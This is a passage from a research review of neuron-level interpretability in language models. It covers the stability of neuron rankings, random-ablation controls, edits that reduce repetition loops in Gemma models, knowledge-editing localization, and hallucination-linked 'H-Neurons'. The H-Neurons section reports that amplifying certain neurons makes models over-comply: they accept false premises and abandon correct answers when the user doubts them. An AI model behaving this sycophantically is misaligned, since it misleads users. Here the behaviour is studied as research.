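| 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 3 |
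| 0.9 | 40 |

Real scores won't follow a normal distribution exactly, but the general point holds. Researchers should report the correlation as well as the number of shared neurons.

Niu and colleagues used another measure that doesn't require a cut-off. They scaled each example's list of scores to length 1, put the n lists into a matrix and calculated:

R² = (σ₁² − 1) / (n − 1)

Here σ₁ is the matrix's largest singular value, which measures how well a single pattern accounts for all the lists. The result is 1 if the lists are all parallel and 0 if they are all at right angles. With two lists, it equals the absolute value of their cosine similarity, so two exactly opposite lists also get a 1. A neuron that helps on one set of questions and hinders on another would therefore look perfectly consistent. To catch this, researchers should also count how many neurons move from one group to the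 other.

Finally, they should test all 20 selections on the same held-out questions. If the lists differ but all change accuracy by a similar amount, the model contains many interchangeable sets of neurons, and NeuronLLM finds one of them. If the effects vary widely, the published results depend partly on which five questions Li and colleagues chose. Repeating the selection with 10, 20 and 50 scoring questions would show how many are needed to produce a stable list.

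### A stable ranking can still be wrong

Finding the same neurons every time wouldn't show that silencing them damages the model. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, compared how stable different rankings are with how well they predict damage to the model. They ranked rows of weight matrices rather than neurons. Silencing a row that holds a neuron's g or u vector switches off that neuron, but the ranking also includes rows from attention blocks and from the matrix of write vectors.

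The researchers calculated each ranking from 8 passages of Wikipedia text and again from 128 passages that included the first 8. For each ranking, they then silenced the lowest-ranked 30% of rows. If a ranking is good, the model should still work well without these rows. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, whose perplexity was 10.6 before any rows were silenced.

| Ranking | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 passages | Jaccard index of the bottom 30% | Perplexity without the bottom 30% |
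|---|---|---|---|
| Weight size times input size | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 360,083 |
| Average activation size | 0.994 | 0.93 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 0.76 | 98 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.913 | 0.64 | 830 |
| Average of the last two rankings | 0.945 | 0.73 | 66 |

Silencing the bottom 30% of rows did by far the most damage with the two most stable rankings. Their bottom 30% hardly changed with more text, but it included many rows that the model needed. In an extreme case, a ranking based on weight size alone is perfectly stable because it uses no text, but silencing its bottom 30% raised perplexity to about 1.05 million. In Qwen3-8B, too, a ranking's stability did not show that it was useful.

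The attribution rankings changed more because they depend on how the model processes each passage. They also improved somewhat with more passages. Increasing the number from 8 to 128 lowered perplexity from 123 to 98 for integrated gradients and from 1,092 to 830 for relevance propagation. For the ranking based on weight and input size, perplexity rose from about 197,000 to 360,000.

The correlations for integrated gradients and relevance propagation are high, but this was an easy test of stability because the larger sample contained the smaller one and 30% of all rows is a very large set. For the bottom 10%, the Jaccard index was only 0.57 for integrated gradients and 0.51 for relevance propagation. NeuronLLM selects about 0.03% of neurons at each end of its ranking, and we might expect those selections to be even less stable.

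Set size also helps explain why attribution methods seem to agree more in this study than in Michael Li and Subramani's. For rows in the feed-forward blocks of Llama-3.1-8B, the bottom 30% by integrated gradients and the bottom 30% by relevance propagation had an index of 0.49, so the two sets shared about two-thirds of their rows. Two random sets of that size would share about 30%.

Eswar and colleagues also tried silencing only the rows that both methods ranked near the bottom. Perplexity was then 10.7, almost the same as in the intact model. This did less harm partly because there were fewer rows than in either method's full set, but agreement between methods still looks like a useful filter. Researchers could apply it to NeuronLLM by running two scoring methods and keeping only the neurons that both put in the same group.

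### Zero or the average?

A neuron's label can also depend on what replaces its activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on one question and averages 5 across the task, and each unit adds 0.5 to the correct letter's logit. Silencing the neuron lowers that logit by 2, so the neuron seems to help. Setting it to its average raises the logit by 0.5, so it seems to hinder. The results differ because silencing measures the neuron's whole contribution, while using the average measures only how its contribution on this question differs from its average contribution.

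Michael Li and Subramani repeated their main experiments with averages, which they took from the contrasting prompts at the same position in the text. For neurons, the conclusions stayed the same:

| | EAP-IG, zero | EAP-IG, average | RelP, zero | RelP, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Specificity gap | 29.4 points | 36.1 points | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

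The larger gaps suggest that silencing neurons causes some general damage, which makes tasks look less distinct. Results for individual models were less consistent. In Llama-3.2-3B Instruct, the necessity of RelP's neurons fell from 0.49 to 0.36.

This is encouraging for studies that silence neurons, but it may not fully apply to NeuronLLM. NeuronLLM can select neurons whose activation is nearly constant, which EAP-IG and RelP tend not to select, and setting those neurons to their average activation would change almost nothing. Repeating NeuronLLM's edits with average activations would show how much of their effect depends on these neurons.

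### Which random neurons make a fair control?

A random control should show how much damage any similar edit would do, so the result depends on what counts as similar. When Eswar and colleagues silenced a random 30% of rows in Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity rose to about 762,000, compared with 830 when relevance propagation chose the rows. They then took the same number of rows from each layer as relevance propagation had, but chose the rows within each layer at random, and perplexity rose to only 459. Since these random rows did less damage than the ones the method had picked, its advantage over the first control in this test came from how many rows it took from each layer.

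Integrated gradients passed the stricter test. The rows it selected gave a perplexity of 98, while a random selection with the same distribution over layers gave 1,301.

Michael Li and Subramani did not match their random neurons by layer, and neither did Li and colleagues. This matters more for NeuronLLM, whose selected neurons cluster in certain layers, than for the specificity gap, which compares one task's neurons with another's.

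One random draw can also be misleading. Eswar and colleagues silenced a random 5% of rows in two conditions, averaging over three draws in each. Perplexity was 101 in one and 5,647 in the other, although the conditions differed only by chance. A likely reason is that a few rows are so important that the result depends on whether a draw includes them. Qin and colleagues found similarly small sets of critical units. A random set of 100 neurons is much less likely to include a critical unit, and random edits in NeuronLLM's experiments barely changed accuracy. A convincing control would still use many draws, with each random set matched to the selected neurons by layer and typical activation size.

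## Do edits to hindering neurons work on new prompts?

A list of neurons that changes from one set of examples to the next can still be useful if editing those neurons fixes the problem on new prompts. NeuronLLM's enhancer passed a limited test of this by raising accuracy on new questions from the same multiple-choice tasks, which need only a one-letter answer. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tried to repair a failure that develops over hundreds of tokens.

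"Neurons that help and neurons that hinder" studies Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google that sometimes get stuck when writing long lists. When asked to list the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, got most of the first 47 entries right and then wrote "Volans" for the other 41. It looped in 7 of 8 attempts at this prompt. Other outputs repeated a short phrase word for word until they reached the length limit.

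The usual remedy is a repetition penalty, which makes a token less likely once it has appeared, but some text has to repeat tokens. With a strong penalty, at least 20 of 30 programs the E4B model wrote contained invented commands or broken syntax.

### Scoring and editing neurons that promote a loop

For each of the three models without experts, the researchers captured an output that looped and scored neurons by gradient times activation. The target function was the log probability of the loop token, the next token in the repeated text:

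score = −Σₚ aₚ × ∂log P(loop token) / ∂aₚ

The sum is over output positions. Because of the minus sign, the score estimates how silencing the neuron would change the log probability. Neurons with negative scores are "pro-loop" and therefore hinder, while those with positive scores are "anti-loop" and therefore help.

Because this score covers only one token at a time and a loop is a property of the whole output, Lazaridis and colleagues used the scores only to pick candidate neurons. They chose between edits by generating complete answers. They ran each of eight prompts with eight random seeds, with and without "thinking" (reasoning that the model writes before its answer). This gave 128 outputs per model, each up to 1,536 tokens long. An automatic detector counted the loops. In a check against human judgement, it caught 36 of 44 repetitive outputs and wrongly flagged 5 of 37 others.

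Each edit multiplies a neuron's write vector by a fixed number, which changes the model permanently:

| Edit | Multiplier | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing | 0 | The neuron writes nothing |
| Weakening | Between 0 and 1 | It writes less |
| Amplifying | More than 1 | It writes more |
| Sign inversion | Less than 0 | It subtracts what it used to add, and the reverse |

In E2B, silencing the three strongest pro-loop neurons in layer 10 left 4 of the original 13 loops, apparently because other neurons could sustain the same failure. Inverting only the strongest neuron removed all 13. Inversion is a stronger edit because it also pushes in the opposite direction. If a neuron adds 1 to the loop word's logit, silencing it lowers the logit by 1, but multiplying its write vector by −1 lowers it by 2. Success with inversion therefore shows that editing the neuron can stop the loops, but it is weaker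 evidence than success with silencing that the neuron was causing them.

The 26B model needed a different method because it is a mixture of experts. Each layer has 128 small feed-forward networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The researchers looked for experts that the router picked more often during a loop than before it. They switched off three whose share of tokens had risen from under 6% to over 60%. This ranking identifies experts that are used more during a loop, but it doesn't measure whether they promote it.

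### Results on held-out prompts

The researchers then tested the same edits, without changing them, on six new prompts with new seeds. Loops fell from 46 to 12 in 384 outputs. The last column gives the average for five random edits, which changed the same number of neurons or experts in the same layers and in the same way.

| Model | Selected edit | Loops in 128 development outputs | Loops in 96 held-out outputs | Held-out loops, random edits |
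|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | Invert one neuron, triple another | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 | 4.6 |
| E4B | Silence 3 neurons | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 | 14.6 |
| 31B | Silence 1,062 neurons | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 | 8.6 |
| 26B | Switch off 3 of 3,840 experts | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 | 5.6 |

The selected edits beat all five random ones in E4B with thinking on or off, in E2B with thinking off, and in 31B with thinking on. Random edits did about as well as the selected one in the 26B model and in E2B with thinking on, where loops were rare. The 31B model with thinking off had no held-out loops to remove.

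Even in 31B, though, some of the improvement had little to do with which neurons the researchers chose. With thinking on, the unedited model looped 13 times, while the five random edits each gave between 5 and 11 loops. Perhaps almost any disturbance prevents some loops. The selected edit gave 10 fewer loops than the unedited model, but only about 6 fewer than the average random edit.

Four of the six new prompts were rewordings of prompts used to choose the edits, and all 46 original loops came from those four. The other two, which asked for the US states and the chemical elements, produced no loops before or after the edits, so there were no loops to repair. When Lazaridis and colleagues allowed for variation between prompts, they estimated an overall reduction of 8.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 18.0, but the interval for each individual model included zero.

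Inverting a single neuron in E2B, the edit referred to in the paper's title, removed every loop in development but worked less well on held-out prompts. There it removed five of the six loops and created three new ones, leaving four.

A larger test used Qwen3.5-4B, a model from another family, and 400 new prompts from a collection built for training models not to loop. Inverting 100 neurons reduced the loops from 181 to 104 by one detector's count and from 74 to 42 by another's. By the first count, the edit removed 111 loops and introduced 34. This is better evidence that an edit can work beyond a handful of prompts, but the researchers report no random edits for Qwen, so we can't tell how much the choice of neurons mattered.

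### Fewer loops, fewer finished answers

An output without a loop can still be a bad answer. Lazaridis and colleagues let the models write up to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens on three difficult prompts, with thinking on. E2B and E4B still rarely looped, and nearly all their outputs ended naturally. The larger models often kept correcting themselves without settling on an answer, which the researchers call doom looping. Each row of the table gives the results for 48 outputs.

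| Model | Repeated until the limit | Kept correcting itself until the limit | Finished naturally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, unedited | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 31B, unedited | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |

The edits reduced repetition, but fewer answers finished. In one output, the 31B model used thousands of tokens on the title of a television episode. The researchers suspect the model lacked the fact, which changing a few neurons would not supply.

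The 31B edit may also have disrupted a useful checking step. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the unedited model completed the list of constellations in 5 of 8 attempts, after checking its list letter by letter. The edited model did this only once. In its other attempts, it skipped the check and then started doom looping.

E2B had a similar problem even with short outputs. With thinking on, the edit raised the number of loops on held-out prompts from 0 to 1 and reduced natural endings from 44 to 33 of 48. Random edits left about 42 natural endings on average, so the selected neurons seem to have helped the model finish its answers. With thinking off, however, the same edit removed all six loops and slightly increased natural endings.

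### Why the rankings only supply candidates

Lazaridis and colleagues repeated their ranking on six looping outputs from E4B and six from 31B. For outputs from the same prompt, the overlap between the top 100 neurons averaged 0.097 in E4B and 0.205 in 31B, where 1 would mean identical lists. Two random lists from the same layer would have an overlap of about 0.01 or less, so the rankings are partly stable, but most of each list changes from one output to another. The overlaps were almost the same for outputs from different prompts, at 0.081 and 0.198. Much of the instability must therefore come from differences between individual outputs rather than between prompts.

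The researchers therefore use attribution to generate candidates. Evidence that an edit works has to come from complete outputs, held-out prompts and random controls.

It might seem safer to edit only neurons that rank highly on several prompts. The researchers tried this in 31B, using prompts about the television series *Firefly* and *The Wire*:

| Neurons silenced in 31B | Loops in 64 development outputs |
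|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| 10 to 33 that ranked highly on both prompts | 9–11 |
| 367 from the top 200 for either prompt | 6 |
| Top 1,000 for *The Wire* | 4 |
| Top 1,000 by the sum of both scores | 1 |
| Top 1,000 for *Firefly* and top 100 for *The Wire* (1,062 in all) | 0 |

Lazaridis and colleagues conclude that each prompt has its own drivers, which the shared lists leave out. However, the shared lists were far smaller than the prompt-specific ones, and loops generally became rarer as the researchers silenced more neurons, so list size could also explain the result. Comparing shared and prompt-specific lists of equal size would separate the two explanations.

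### The strongest layer need not be the best one to edit

In E2B, the signal for the loop was strongest in layers 13 to 15. At one point in a looping list of constellations, the model gave "Scor", the start of "Scorpius", a probability of 99.997%. Silencing the feed-forward block in layer 13 cut this to 1.7%, and silencing the one in layer 15 cut it to 0.2%. But removing neurons that promoted the loop from layer 15 made the loops worse, because the model settled on a different constellation. Editing layers 10 and 12 worked, although silencing a whole block there had almost no effect on "Scor".

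The researchers attribute the effect to a tiny push from the layer-10 neuron at each position, which adds up over hundreds of tokens. Silencing the neuron at the loop position changed the probability of "Scor" by less than 0.01 percentage points. That doesn't show that the push is tiny, because the probability was 99.997%, and removing even a full logit of support would lower it by only about 0.005 points. The neuron may matter more earlier in the list, when no name is yet so probable and a small push can change which one the model writes.

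Earlier work on facts found a similar mismatch. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence and then restores the original activity in a few layers at a time. In one example, adding noise to "Space Needle" reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. If restoring certain layers brings back the right answer, those layers are assumed to store the fact.

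Hase and colleagues then rewrote 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by changing one feed-forward layer at a time. Edits to a layer were generally no more successful for facts with a stronger tracing effect there, which suggests that tracing does not show where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative in layer 6 (−0.13) and close to zero in most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

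Rewriting was more than 96% successful on average in eight of the nine layers tested, so tracing had little variation in success left to explain. If rewriting a fact works in almost any layer, success in one layer is weak evidence that the model stored the fact there.

The traced location can also change with the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports layer 12, 16 or 20 for the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, depending on which of three sentences is used. Averages over many facts are a better guide to the general region. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words in any order. Tracing and editing both pointed to early and middle layers, but the ranges did not match exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers by measuring which edits worked.

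### Neurons that predict false answers

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons linked to hallucination, meaning plausible but false answers. They asked each model TriviaQA questions ten times each, then kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining to answer.

For each neuron, they divided the length of the vector it wrote by the length of the whole feed-forward block's output. They averaged this share over the words that stated the answer and, separately, over the rest of the response. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise the answer words of false responses, with a penalty that set most neurons' weights to zero. The neurons with positive weights, called "H-Neurons", made up between 0.001% and 0.035% of the neurons in the six models tested.

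A vector's length does not depend on its direction, so a positive weight means only that a neuron contributes more when the answer is false. The neuron could still be pushing towards the right answer. This makes the method quite different from the signed scores in NeuronLLM and the loop study.

H-Neurons predicted fairly well whether an answer was true or false. On balanced sets of true and false answers, where guessing gives 50%, classifiers using H-Neurons were 70% to 84% accurate on TriviaQA, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers using equal numbers of random neurons. The H-Neuron classifiers were also more accurate on biomedical questions in every model. On questions about things that don't exist, their accuracy was 96.7% in Llama-3.3-70B but only 43.1% in Llama-3.1-8B, below the 50.6% for random neurons.

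Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activations by values from 0 to 3. As the multiplier rose, models generally became more likely to accept a false premise (such as that cats have feathers), adopt false information from the prompt, or abandon a correct answer when the user doubted it. In Gemma-3-4B, though, the tendency to give in to the user rose and then fell. The researchers interpret these neurons as promoting "over-compliance", a readiness to go along with the user even when this makes the answer false.

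These tests don't show whether silencing H-Neurons makes a model's answers more accurate, and two later studies suggest that it doesn't. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to select nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B. Silencing them lowered TriviaQA accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Accuracy should have risen if the selected neurons hindered correct answers, though Cavus and colleagues take the drop as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect.

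Accuracy may have fallen because Cavus and colleagues counted a refusal as a wrong answer. Suppose a model gives 50 right and 50 false answers. After an edit, it gives 47 right and 30 false answers and declines to answer 23 times. Its accuracy has fallen by 3 points, even though it gives 20 fewer false answers. Silencing H-Neurons could have this effect if they make the model more likely to answer. General damage to the model could also explain the fall, but they did not test for it.

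*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) reports that silencing or amplifying H-Neurons in three models changed error rates by less than one percentage point. The paper also tests how well the classifiers carry over between six subjects, using AUROC, the chance that a classifier rates a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random right one. The average was 0.783 when classifiers were tested on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 when they were tested on a different one. Guessing would give 0.5. One classifier trained on computer code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so the activity that signalled errors in code tended to accompany correct answers to moral questions. Some of the tasks, such as spotting security flaws in code, are quite different from inventing facts, which may explain part of the drop.

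The choice of neurons is unstable here too. Cavus and colleagues found that 19 of 22 selected neurons were strongly correlated with others the classifier left out. When two neurons rise and fall together, the classifier can predict almost as well with just one of them, and which one is selected may be arbitrary. But silencing the selected neuron leaves the other one working.

The loop study is therefore better evidence for hindering neurons than H-Neurons is, at least in E4B, where silencing three neurons removed far more loops than random edits did. H-Neurons shows that a small set of neurons can help predict errors and influence how readily a model goes along with a user, but those neurons have not been shown to lower factual accuracy.

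### What to check after an edit

A repair needs to be checked against more than the failure it targets:

| Outcome | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct, false and declined answers, counted separately, and how much of a requested list is complete |
| Fluency | Repetition, broken sentences and natural endings, at several output lengths |
| Other tasks | Unrelated benchmarks, and tasks that need the behaviour the edit suppresses |

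The last check matters because repetition and compliance are often useful. Programs reuse commands, and a model summarising a document should follow the document even where it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Hase and colleagues make a similar check when they test edited facts. Besides measuring whether an edit carries over to paraphrases, they measure whether it wrongly spreads to related subjects. After an edit about Paris, for instance, the model's answers about Marseille should stay the same.

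Benchmarks also need enough questions to detect damage. Lazaridis and colleagues tested each edited Gemma model on 500 questions from each of three benchmarks not used to choose the edits. None of the 12 changes in score was statistically significant. But E2B's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell by 3.4 points, with a 95% interval from a loss of 8.4 to a gain of 1.6. Narrowing that interval from ±5 points to ±1 would take about 25 times as many questions, or 12,500. Comparing the original and edited models' answers question by question would reduce the number needed.
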